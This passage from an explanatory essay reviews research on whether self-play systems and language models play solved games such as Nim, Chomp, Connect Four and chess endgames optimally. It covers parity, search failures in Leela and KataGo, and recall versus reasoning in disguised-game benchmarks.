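The comparison with Nim also depends on the notation. Nim looks easy in binary because its rule treats each digit separately. If heap sizes were given as single numbers, the nim-sum would also need more and more straight pieces as the heaps grew. Wythoff's game has its own convenient notation, in which each place stands for a Fibonacci number (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and no two ones are adjacent. For example, 4 is written as 101 because it is 3 + 1.

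| Smaller heap | In Fibonacci notation | Larger heap | In Fibonacci notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 1000 |
| 4 | 101 | 7 | 1010 |
| 6 | 1001 | 10 | 10010 |

In every losing pair, the smaller number ends in an even number of zeros (possibly none), and the larger number is the same string with one more zero at the end. *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026) credits Aviezri Fraenkel with describing the losing positions in this notation. *Deciding game invariance* (2014) gives a small automaton that recognises them by reading the digits in order with a fixed amount of memory. A small recurrent network could do the same for heaps of any size.

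Even with heaps in ordinary notation, a program can identify losing positions quickly. *The ⋆-operator and Invariant Subtraction Games* (2010) describes a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits. So a formula that a program can compute quickly may still be hard for a particular kind of network to compute. A better notation can make it much easier for the network, but choosing one usually requires knowing the winning rule.

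### Written weights and trained weights

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) compared weights written by language models with weights learned through training, using the same 57,289-weight network. The tasks were 20 unpublished puzzle games with several levels each. With weights written by the best language model, the network succeeded in 56% of attempts on levels that model had not seen. Training the network on the levels shown to the models gave at most 11%. The network could fit the unseen levels when trained on them directly, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the trained network's low score.

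This comparison favours the written weights, because the language models read each game's source code and the trained networks had only the levels. Lehmann acknowledges that the comparison is mainly one of access to information. The four strongest models also did far better when they wrote ordinary Python programs, which succeeded in 97–100% of attempts.

He also tried to improve the written networks with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the first update removed most of their success. Random changes of the same size did similar damage. This resembles Hahn and Rofin's account of parity in transformers, where weights close to the correct ones compute something quite different. If good weights for Nim are also isolated, training would have little chance of finding them, even if a network could represent the strategy.

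### Larger boards

Riis's recurrent network is the easiest of his three constructions to extend to more heaps, because it repeats the same update for each heap. Larger heaps would still need more memory for the extra binary digits. His trained networks have inputs for exactly 20 heaps, and the handwritten Nim network has inputs for three. Schulman's network could take a varying number of heaps, but in his letters he reports no test on more heaps than it was trained on.

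A transformer's solution may not work on longer inputs, even if the transformer can accept them. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* notes that one earlier construction for parity labels the i-th of n bits with the fraction i/n, so every label changes when the string gets longer.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has many input strings on which changing any single bit leaves its answer the same. Parity has no such strings, because changing any bit changes the parity. Trained transformers showed a similar tendency in experiments, and the paper concludes that they can't learn parity once the input is long enough. This presumably applies only to transformers that answer in one step, since those that write out intermediate results have learned parity on strings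 of up to 256 bits.

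## Do self-play systems miss optimal moves in other games?

Self-play systems also miss optimal moves in games other than Nim. Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style systems on Connect Four and on Chomp, an impartial game in which players remove squares from a grid, and checked their moves with exact solvers. The standard system never played a perfect game of Connect Four, or of Chomp on a non-square board.

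### Connect Four and oblong Chomp boards

For Connect Four, the researchers used the solver that counts slower wins as mistakes. For Chomp, they wrote a program that computes Grundy numbers.

The researchers trained three networks for each version of the system, each from a different random starting point, and recorded 60 complete games of the finished systems playing against themselves. They also tested a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

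| | Connect Four | Chomp 9 × 10 | Chomp 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system, complete games | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Standard system, sampled positions | 33 of 56 | 17 of 34 | 14 of 35 |
| With earlier positions, complete games | not tested | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| With earlier positions, sampled positions | not tested | 6 of 34 | 10 of 35 |
| With oracle labels, complete games | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
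| With oracle labels, sampled positions | 43 of 56 | 34 of 34 | 29 of 35 |
| Perfect games with oracle labels | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The rates for the two games aren't directly comparable. A Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves, and often several are optimal. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the first player chooses from 110 squares, and only one is a winning move. The standard system chose a losing first move in every game on both Chomp boards, and became reliable only when few squares were left.

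The Connect Four figure also includes mistakes that didn't affect the result. Kong and colleagues print one game by the standard system in full, and the solver marks eight of its 39 moves as wrong. Five turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The other three only delayed a win or hastened a loss. If only the first five counted as mistakes, the system would have scored 87% in this game instead of 79%.

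The systems played only 7,000 training games on each Chomp board and 14,000 of Connect Four, while Zhou and Riis's seven-heap Nim system played at least 42,000. Kong and colleagues tested only the final version of each network and didn't vary the amount of search, so a longer run might do better.

Their records also suggest how often self-play produces wrong labels. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that were theoretically lost. For the standard system on the two Chomp boards, the figures were 3.1% and 4.3%, but these leave out winning positions that the player went on to lose. In the printed 9 × 10 game, eight of the first nine positions would get the wrong label, and only three of those eight are lost positions that the player won. All the later positions would get the right label. One would expect this pattern if a system learns the endings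 well before it learns the openings.

Adding the previous two positions to the network's input, as Riis's work on Nim suggested, didn't help. Kong and colleagues point out that a Chomp move, unlike a Nim move, removes a whole corner of the board and can change many of the remaining options at once.

### Training with the oracle's answers

Kong and colleagues then added the oracle's answers to the training. The search and the value network's targets stayed the same, but the policy network had an extra term in its loss:

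total loss = policy loss + value loss − λ · Σ q(m) log p(m).

Here p(m) is the probability that the policy network gives to move m, and q(m) is a target that divides nearly all its weight equally among the optimal moves. The factor λ sets how much the oracle's answers count. The extra term is smallest when p matches q.

On the 10 × 11 board, this took the system from no perfect games to 60 out of 60. The network's design hadn't changed, so the standard system failed in games from the starting position because its own search and results hadn't provided enough information to find the right weights, not because the network lacked capacity.

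Even so, the perfect games did not test whether the system could take advantage of a mistake. All 793 marked moves were the first player's, because the first player never left the second a winning position. On the 9 × 10 board, where the first player sometimes made mistakes, the second player had a winning position 228 times and found a winning move in 89.5% of those positions.

The sampled positions include such cases, but very few. With 29 of 35 correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 66% to 93%. Even the perfect score on the 9 × 10 board is compatible with one mistake in ten positions. Each sample was also split among three networks, which leaves about a dozen positions per network.

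A much larger test would have been easy. The 9 × 10 board has 92,378 possible positions and the 10 × 11 board has 352,716, counting the empty board. The solver has to work through all of them to find the Grundy number of the full board, so the researchers already had the answers and would only have needed to run the networks on the positions.

Play improved less in Connect Four. The average first mistake came about four moves later, but the longest run of optimal moves stayed at 17, and there were still no perfect games. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the game's deeper tactics and the finer distinctions in the oracle's labels. The stricter scoring also contributes, because a player could win from every winning position and still not play a game that counts as perfect.

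It may be possible to improve the training signal without an oracle. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network on targets computed with the rule for solving a game backwards, rather than on the final result of the game. They used the network's current estimates in place of the true values, so a bad estimate of the next position affects a position's target, but a blunder later in the game does not.

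They tested the method on 3,000 Connect Four positions and 445 positions from 7 × 7 Hex, with 20 networks for each game. Its values were more accurate than those of their AlphaZero system. A player that used these values to look only one move ahead was also competitive with AlphaZero's full tree search and used much less computation. They didn't try Nim or Chomp, where the comparison would help show how much of the difficulty comes from wrong labels.

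### Square Chomp boards

The standard system seemed to have no trouble on square boards. Kong and colleagues print games on the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards in which it played perfectly. They reasonably treat these games as a check that their program works, but the games aren't good evidence of general skill at Chomp.

The first player's opening left two equal arms, one row and one column, which made the rest of the game Nim with two heaps. The first player then copied the opponent's moves. The Grundy numbers in the printed games match those of Nim. For example, the number for arms of eight and seven squares is 8 ⊕ 7 = 15. Two-heap Nim was one of the easy games in Friedman's challenge. In both printed games, the second player removed only one square at a time, so the first player never had to match a larger move.

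The copying rule is correct but covers only some positions. If the first row and first column are equally long and the diagonal square is still there, taking that square always wins. If only the two arms are left and their lengths differ, making them equal always wins. Testing whether a player understands more than copying therefore requires positions that the rule doesn't cover.

The smallest example is a board of two rows and three columns. Taking the diagonal square leaves one arm of two squares and another of one, and the opponent wins by making them equal. The only winning move is to take the square in the far corner. A player that knew only the opening and the copying rule would have no reason to choose it.

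On a 9 × 9 board, the tester could make the first move and remove the last column. The system would then face nine rows of eight, where its usual opening loses. A system that soon learned the correct opening while playing thousands of games from the full board may have had little practice with this position. The tester could also check all 48,620 positions of the 9 × 9 board and report separately on those the copying strategy doesn't cover. If the system did well on those, it must have learned more than copying. If it did no better than chance, its perfect games would be the result of one reliable plan.

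### Does difficulty with Nim extend to every impartial game?

Zhou and Riis use the Sprague–Grundy theorem to argue that their findings about learning Nim extend to many other impartial games. Their best example is Sprouts, the game of joining dots. They describe a small Sprouts position with Grundy number 3 that can't interact with anything around it. A game of n copies of this position is equivalent to Nim with n heaps of three counters, so a system that could play every Sprouts position perfectly would also have to play this version of Nim perfectly.

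This argument works for experts, who must handle every position. It doesn't show that a system will meet such positions in ordinary games, or that it needs to understand them to win from the usual starting position. The theorem also doesn't show how easily a network can learn a particular game.

Chomp is a useful test of the claim because a small change to the board makes a big difference. Kong and colleagues used the same kind of system on 9 × 9 and 9 × 10 boards, with the same rules. It won on the 9 × 9 board by copying its opponent's moves, but got the first move wrong on the 9 × 10 board. Both games are impartial, so impartiality can't explain the difference.

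The failures on oblong Chomp boards don't establish that parity was the cause either. Nobody knows a simple formula for the game's winning moves, and most positions don't split into separate heaps. The standard system also failed to play perfectly at Connect Four, which is partisan. These results support the weaker claim that self-play often misses optimal moves when its games give it too little practice or poor labels. Parity is one reason a game might be hard in this way.

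Some games have simple winning rules that don't involve parity. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2017) proposed a family of such games for testing learning systems because a simple linear formula gives the best move in any position and researchers can adjust the difficulty.

In the standard game of this kind, an attacker tries to move a piece to the top of a ladder. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves up one step. A piece k steps from the top has a weight of 1/2ᵏ. If the total weight is less than 1, the defender wins by always destroying the heavier group. The surviving group has at most half the total weight, and moving up a step doubles it, so the total stays below 1 and no piece reaches the top. If the total is at least 1,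 the attacker can divide the pieces so that each group weighs at least 1/2, and wins by doing so every turn.

For example, three pieces two steps from the top have a total weight of 3/4, so the defender wins. A fourth piece brings the total to 1, so the attacker can win by splitting the pieces into two pairs. One pair survives and moves up a step, and one of those two pieces reaches the top on the next turn.

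A network can easily represent this weighted total, and most of the pieces usually give a fair idea of who is ahead. A tester can make the game harder by adding steps to the ladder or by starting with a total close to 1, where small errors matter. Raghu and colleagues still found these games challenging for the learning methods of the time, so a game can be hard to learn even when its rule doesn't involve parity. Training the same system on this game and on Nim, with boards of similar size, would isolate the effect of parity better than comparing Nim with chess.

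### Nim inside chess

Chess positions can contain something like Nim because players aren't allowed to pass. A player is in *zugzwang* when every legal move makes the position worse. In many endgames, both sides have a few harmless pawn moves, and whoever runs out of them has to make a damaging move. The result can depend on whether the number of harmless moves is odd or even. A losing Nim position is always zugzwang, since the player to move would be winning if passing were legal.

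Zhou and Riis built a position of this kind for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. On the right side of the board, whoever moves first loses. The pawns on the left provide the spare moves, which they compare to Nim heaps of three and two where a player takes at most two counters per turn. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4, which is like taking one counter from the heap of three to make the heaps equal.

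(The comparison isn't exact. In the Nim game, taking both counters from the heap of two would also win, because a player can answer one counter with two, or two with one, in the remaining heap of three. The chess position has no second winning move.)

Leela's policy network gave the winning move a probability of 20.7% and a losing pawn move 50.4%. But its value network correctly gave White a better chance of winning after the winning move (90.3%) than after the pawn move (18.4%). The search switched to the winning move after evaluating three positions.

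This is quite different from what happened on the larger Nim boards, where both networks failed, so the search had no reliable guidance. One specially built position is also weak evidence about how Leela handles parity. Zhou and Riis write that Leela generally struggles with zugzwang and similar themes, but they give no error rate for such positions.

### Missed checkmates

Their most serious example doesn't appear to involve parity. In a game against Stockfish 12, another leading chess program, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Its policy network gave the first move of the mate a probability of 16.5% and a different move, a check, 35.9%. The value network gave the two moves similar chances of winning, 63.5% and 64.5%. The search still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that the alpha-beta search in conventional chess programs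 would typically find such a mate almost at once, since it doesn't use a policy network to select which moves to examine.

Leela also failed on a famous composed puzzle in which White has to give up a bishop while already behind in material. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the forced mate. It spent 92.5% of the search on positions after a tempting capture and only 7.4% on those after the correct first move. The sacrifice looks bad until the search reaches the end of the mating line, so a small early preference for the capture was enough to keep most of the search away from that line.

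Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more specific cause by examining the 15 layers of Leela's network. They ran the network's internal activity after each layer through the final step that produces the move probabilities, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They tested it on chess puzzles with one clearly winning line.

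In many puzzles, the network's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output was wrong. The study compared 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When this preference was weakened by altering the network's activity, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

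This preference for safe moves is a shortcut that fails in rare positions. The network had the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's search would have put almost all of the training target's weight on the solution, so the target didn't cause the error. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output was also higher for the position after the right move, so a search would often correct the mistake. None of this involves parity, so a tester can't tell from a missed move alone what kind of error the network made.

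### Checking Leela against endgame tables

Measuring how common such mistakes are requires checking many positions. Chess as a whole is unsolved, but researchers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and stored the results in endgame tables. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tables to check Leela on every position where a mistake was possible in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, not if it only delayed a win.

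Training and search both greatly reduced errors. Across 4.7 million positions with king and pawn against king and pawn, a network from early in training chose a wrong move in 10%, and a strong network in 0.44%. With 400 rounds of search per move, the strong network's error rate fell to 0.009%, or 423 positions.

Haque (2021), a master's thesis with the same title, added a five-piece endgame in which a king, queen and rook play against a king and queen. The table gives the strong network's average error rates.

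| Search rounds per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

With 1,600 rounds, Leela still made a mistake in about one of every 3,600 five-piece positions. Error rates rise steeply from column to column, but the number of pieces may not fully explain the increase. The last column covers a random sample from a single endgame, which Haque chose partly because it contains difficult positions.

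Haque also sorted the positions by how many moves away the win or loss was. Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances for which the table has few positions, even when the win was very close. This would fit Zhou and Riis's suggestion that networks learn best what appears most often in their training. But Haque counted positions in the table, not in Leela's training games, and left checking the training games for later work. With 400 rounds of search, mistakes remained only where the result was far away.

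But more search doesn't always help. In one position with a pawn on each side, White wins by advancing the pawn two squares and only draws with a king move. The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but the value network scored the position after the king move slightly higher. The search followed the value network and chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 rounds. At about 2,200 rounds it reached positions where the win was obvious, and by 2,700 it had switched to the pawn move. In a five-piece position, the search was right for the first 36 rounds and then wrong until it had run more than 80,000.

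In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) compared the two programs' networks, without search, on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela's highest error rate was 4.6%, in drawn positions with a queen against a rook. In endgames with queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions where Stockfish made a mistake, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Stockfish's network was therefore more likely to make a mistake when White was attacking the pawn, though the figures don't show why.

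These rates depend a good deal on the network. Sadmine and colleagues' version of Leela missed the win in almost 1% of positions with a king and queen against a lone king, one of the first endgames beginners learn, while Haque's strong network missed none.

Overall, Leela did far better in these endgames than Zhou and Riis's system did at Nim. In the four- and five-piece endgames, 400 rounds of search removed more than 95% of Leela's mistakes. Search works well when the value network correctly evaluates most of the positions that the search reaches, and in chess the pieces on the board usually indicate who is winning. But Leela had vastly more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the games themselves.

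### Go endgames that split into parts

Some Go endgames resemble Nim. Secure stones can divide the board into separate areas, so that each move affects only one of them. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, much as the nim-sum combines heap sizes. The areas' values are more complicated than Grundy numbers because Go is partisan.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They began with 22 composed problems in which White can win by half a point, so choosing a slightly less valuable area can lose the game. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of attempts without search and 73.6% with a search of 100 positions. Its success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew to about 100,000 positions.

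KataGo did better on 126 positions from perfectly played games. Many of these positions had several winning moves and fewer areas left to contest. It scored 94.3% without search and 98.3% with a small search. But winning a complete game requires a series of correct moves. Starting from 120 winning positions against the exact solver, KataGo won 109 games and lost 11, according to the talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024). The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side.

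Husna and Müller also tested whether KataGo could find the move with the greatest local value, in positions where one move was at least as good as every other by this measure. On the positions from perfect games, the strong network without search chose such a move 82.4% of the time and a winning move 92.6% of the time, so it often found a winning move without identifying the most valuable area. This resembles a champion's skill more than an expert's, since a less valuable move is good enough only when the position leaves some room for error.

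One of the composed problems has a single winning move. KataGo's policy network gave that move a probability of about 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. During a search of more than 200,000 positions, KataGo switched between the three losing moves and never chose the winning one. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although White wins with perfect play.

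## Do language models play solved games by reasoning or by recall?

A self-play system starts with only the rules and has to learn how to win. Language models have almost certainly been trained on Bouton's solution to Nim, since it appears in textbooks, encyclopedias and programming exercises. They can also write out the nim-sum one binary digit at a time before choosing a move, and intermediate steps make parity much easier to compute.

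A language model could find a winning move in Nim by remembering the right move for that position, by remembering Bouton's rule and doing the arithmetic, or by looking ahead through the possible replies without using the rule. Remembering the move is recall and looking ahead is reasoning, but applying a remembered rule involves some of both.

Remembered positions don't help on an unfamiliar board, Bouton's rule doesn't help in a game that works differently, and looking ahead becomes impractical when there are too many replies to consider. An exact solver can grade a model's moves in all these situations, so researchers can in principle tell which method the model relies on by where it makes mistakes.

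### Early results

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 on ten games, including Nim, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Each match-up consisted of 50 games, and the model moved first in half of them. The score was

(wins − losses) / games played,

which runs from −1 to 1. The models did much better than a random player. But against a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move, they all scored −1 in the games without chance or hidden information, which means they lost practically every time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

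The researchers also read 157 of GPT-4's turns to see what went wrong. In about 45% of the cases they classified, the move didn't follow the model's own plan. About 10% involved a calculation mistake, such as getting an XOR wrong in Nim. So GPT-4 at least sometimes attempted the nim-sum calculation, but didn't always get it right.

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaNIM Arena, a set of impartial games. Its version of Nim has a single heap from which players take one, two or three counters. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four, which is much simpler than computing a nim-sum.

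In Fibonacci Nim, the first player may take any number of counters except the whole heap, and then each player may take up to twice as many as the opponent just took. To find the opening move, a player writes the heap size as a sum of non-adjacent Fibonacci numbers, as in the notation for Wythoff's game, and takes the smallest. A heap of 20 is 13 + 5 + 2, so the winning move is to take two. In Kayles, players knock down one pin or two adjacent pins from a row.

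| Game | Positions | GPT-4o | Average of five models | Average after writing out a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, one heap | 20 | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Fibonacci Nim | 11 | 33% | 37% | 47% |
| Chomp | 20 | 18% | 18% | 24% |
| Kayles | 18 | 19% | 27% | 40% |

Each percentage is the share of moves that were optimal. For the last column, the model first had to restate the game and describe a general winning strategy. This raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on Kayles from 1% to 42%, so the model could produce useful information about the game that it hadn't been using. The scores are fairly rough, though, because each game had at most 20 positions.

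The low scores outside Nim may mean that the models relied on familiar rules, or only that the other games take more work. Oh and colleagues attribute the small gain in Chomp to the lack of a known general formula. However, their Chomp boards were square, so if the test used full boards, the models missed a simple copying strategy.

### Near-perfect Nim and lost games of Connect Four

In August 2026, Rada and Lisý reported results for nine newer models, which they divided into efficient, intermediate and frontier tiers. Each model played 100 games of Nim and 100 of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The Nim games started with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 counters, and whoever took the last counter lost, a rule that changes Bouton's strategy only at the very end of the game.

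The table gives each model's share of optimal moves against the perfect opponent and the number of Nim games out of 100 that it won against two weaker opponents.

| Model | Tier | Nim | Tic-tac-toe | Nim wins against random play | Nim wins against tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Efficient | 95.5% | 88.0% | 96 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Efficient | 100% | 95.6% | 100 | 95 |
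| GPT-OSS 120B | Efficient | 98.0% | 90.1% | 95 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | Intermediate | 99.3% | 92.2% | 88 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Intermediate | 100% | 99.5% | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Intermediate | 100% | 94.9% | 98 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier | 100% | 98.1% | 100 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | Frontier | 100% | 95.7% | 99 | 94 |

The tree search used 1,000 simulations per move, as in the 2024 tests, and now even the weaker models won most of their Nim games against it. Eight of the nine models were also more accurate at Nim than at tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest this is because Nim has a short formula, while a tic-tac-toe player has to keep track of lines, blocks and double threats.

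GPT-5 mini's games against the perfect opponent gave an incomplete picture of how well it played. It made about one mistake in those games, but lost 12 games to a player that moved at random. When GPT-5 mini moved second, it started in a winning position, and the two opponents played much alike because the perfect player chose at random whenever all its moves lost. The difference must therefore come mostly from the 50 games that GPT-5 mini started.

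In those games, the perfect opponent never gave GPT-5 mini a chance to win, so none of the model's moves counted towards the 99.3%. The random player soon made mistakes, which gave the model winning positions that it had never had against the perfect player. Someone who played those 50 games perfectly would lose fewer than two on average, since the random player would have to find every winning move by luck. GPT-5 mini probably failed to win about ten games that it could have won.

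This could mean that it remembered some positions better than others, but it could also have miscalculated. There was a similar result in tic-tac-toe, where GPT-OSS drew 80 games against the perfect opponent and only 68 against the weaker tree search. Most of the difference came from moves that were illegal or that the program couldn't read. Rada and Lisý suggest that unfamiliar positions may explain the result.

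For Connect Four, the researchers tested only the frontier models. Each of the three won all ten games against a random player but won none of its ten games against a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move. On average, GPT-5.4 made 10.9 moves before the game ended, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 13.9 and GLM-5.2 made 6.2. Each model moved first in half of the games, and the first player can always win with perfect play.

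Connect Four has no short formula like the nim-sum, so a player has to look ahead or remember many positions. The models seem to have done neither well enough. We can't tell where the models went wrong, because Rada and Lisý didn't grade individual moves. They say the game is too large to do this easily, but Kong and colleagues did it for their self-play systems. The result may also not hold for the stronger language models released since.

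### Disguised games

Rada and Lisý tried to separate recall from reasoning by changing how a game looked but not its possible moves and outcomes. In the simplest disguise for tic-tac-toe, they left out the name and replaced X and O with B and W. Another was the magic-square game, in which three numbers must add up to 15. A harder version adds five to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. In the last disguise, players cross a river of width 15 in three jumps, and each jump length can be claimed only once.

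They also counted how often the summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe. The table gives the share of optimal moves and, in brackets, the share of summaries that named the game.

| Model | Ordinary | Magic square | Magic square plus five | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% (93%) | 78.5% (42%) | 84.4% (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% (92%) | 99.1% (26%) | 70.3% (19%) |
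| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% (95%) | 77.9% (54%) | 83.5% (74%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% (59%) | 97.1% (58%) | 95.3% (86%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% (83%) | 99.5% (41%) | 100% (76%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% (100%) | 98.6% (63%) | 72.1% (44%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% (58%) | 99.5% (44%) | 99.1% (71%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% (99%) | 100% (83%) | 100% (98%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% (91%) | 93.7% (28%) | 95.9% (76%) |

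No model did worse on the plain magic square than on ordinary tic-tac-toe, and most did slightly better. The magic square is a well-known puzzle, which may have helped. The harder disguises had little effect on most models, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite dropped 25 percentage points on the river story and Qwen 3.5 dropped 23.

The models also wrote more before each move when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4 produced about 810 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe, 1,810 in the magic square and 3,590 in the river story. It might have played the disguised games worse if it had been limited to 810 tokens per move.

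The three disguises for Nim had less effect. In one, players dim light bulbs instead of removing counters. In another, they add counters until each heap reaches a target size, and in the third, they help four characters escape across a grid. The frontier models stayed above 99%. GPT-OSS dropped the most, from 98.0% to 91.7% in the version where players add counters. But the disguises hid the game poorly. Even in that version, GLM-5.2 named Nim in 71% of its summaries, GPT-5.4 in 76%, and the other models in at least 89%.

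### What naming the game can tell us

Rada and Lisý argue that the models' mistakes come more from poor reasoning during the game than from faulty memory. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rarely named tic-tac-toe in the plus-five version but played it almost perfectly.

This is reasonable evidence that the model didn't need to match the familiar board and symbols, but much weaker evidence about what it did instead. As the researchers acknowledge, the model may have recognised tic-tac-toe without naming it. This is especially hard to rule out because they had only summaries of its reasoning. The model could also have remembered that 5 is the best first number to take in the magic square, without thinking about tic-tac-toe.

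If a model names the game, that doesn't prove it recalled its moves either. To recognise tic-tac-toe in a story about jumping across a river, the model has to work out that the winning sets of jumps match the lines of a grid. It may then choose a move by looking ahead on that grid instead of remembering one.

The river story also shows that naming the game doesn't explain the results very well. Between the plus-five version and the story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's naming rate fell by only seven points, but its share of optimal moves fell by 29. The model may have had trouble keeping track of the story's rules. It would be more useful to compare moves within the same disguise to see whether the model played better when its summary named the game.

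Another limitation is that the games are small. The Nim board [1, 3, 5, 7] has 384 positions, or only 143 if the order of the heaps doesn't matter. It is also a famous board, used in the 1961 film *Last Year at Marienbad*. A model could get a perfect score on it by remembering the answers, calculating the nim-sum or searching the whole game.

### Following unfamiliar rules

A model can also fail at a disguised game because it loses track of the position, even if its strategy is good. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested position tracking separately. The researchers gave four models the rules of 35 games as logical formulas and asked for the exact position after five given moves. They then replaced the meaningful names in the rules with random strings, numbered placeholders or unrelated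 dictionary words.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS lost most of its score. Dictionary words were the hardest disguise, probably because their ordinary meanings misled the models. A story could cause similar trouble, so random strings may be a better way to disguise a game.

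They also found a case in which the models followed the rules they expected instead of the ones they were given. The description of a trading game left out two rules, so as written, players who bought or grew one kind of goods lost any other kind they held. The two Gemini models simulated the game as if players kept those goods. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. A model that recognises Nim may likewise apply the usual rules even when the tester has changed them.

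### Knowing the rule and applying it

In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models play Nim against themselves in eight languages. Each game started with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters. This position has a nim-sum of 2, and the only winning first move is to take two counters from the heap of three. A player choosing at random among the twelve legal moves would make it about 8% of the time.

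| Share of winning first moves | English | French | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.8% | 24.6% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.6% | 31.3% | 8.0% | 10.8% |

Qwen mentioned the nim-sum strategy about 150,000 times in English and 160,000 times in French, but found the winning move less than a third as often in French. Its problem in French was therefore applying the rule rather than recalling it. In Hebrew, it mentioned the strategy only about 20,000 times, so it probably had trouble both recalling and applying it.

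Ministral switched to a Latin script in only 3.7% of its Arabic games, but those games contained 70% of the references to the strategy. The board and the numbers were the same in every language, so the language must have affected whether the model recalled the rule.

Gemma's scores are harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues marked only the first move from one starting position. Gemma may have calculated the nim-sum correctly in every language, but it could also have got a perfect score by recalling a single memorised move.

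General rules can also help a model that already has examples. Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a store of its earlier tic-tac-toe moves, with comments on whether each was good, and it drew 82.6% of its games against the perfect opponent. When it also had a short list of general rules based on the earlier games, it drew 86.8%.

### The effect of written reasoning

Rada and Lisý varied the reasoning effort for two models in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and both played better with more effort. More time to reason shouldn't make much difference if a model just remembers the best move for each position.

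| Reasoning effort | GPT-5 nano: optimal moves | Tokens per move | GPT-5 mini: optimal moves | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.1% | 1,055 | 75.8% | 351 |
| Medium | 84.3% | 3,527 | 88.7% | 763 |
| High | 88.0% | 7,248 | 92.2% | 1,899 |

Written reasoning clearly contributed to these models' play. They could have used it to look ahead, to check a remembered move or to avoid misreading the board, but the scores don't distinguish between these uses.

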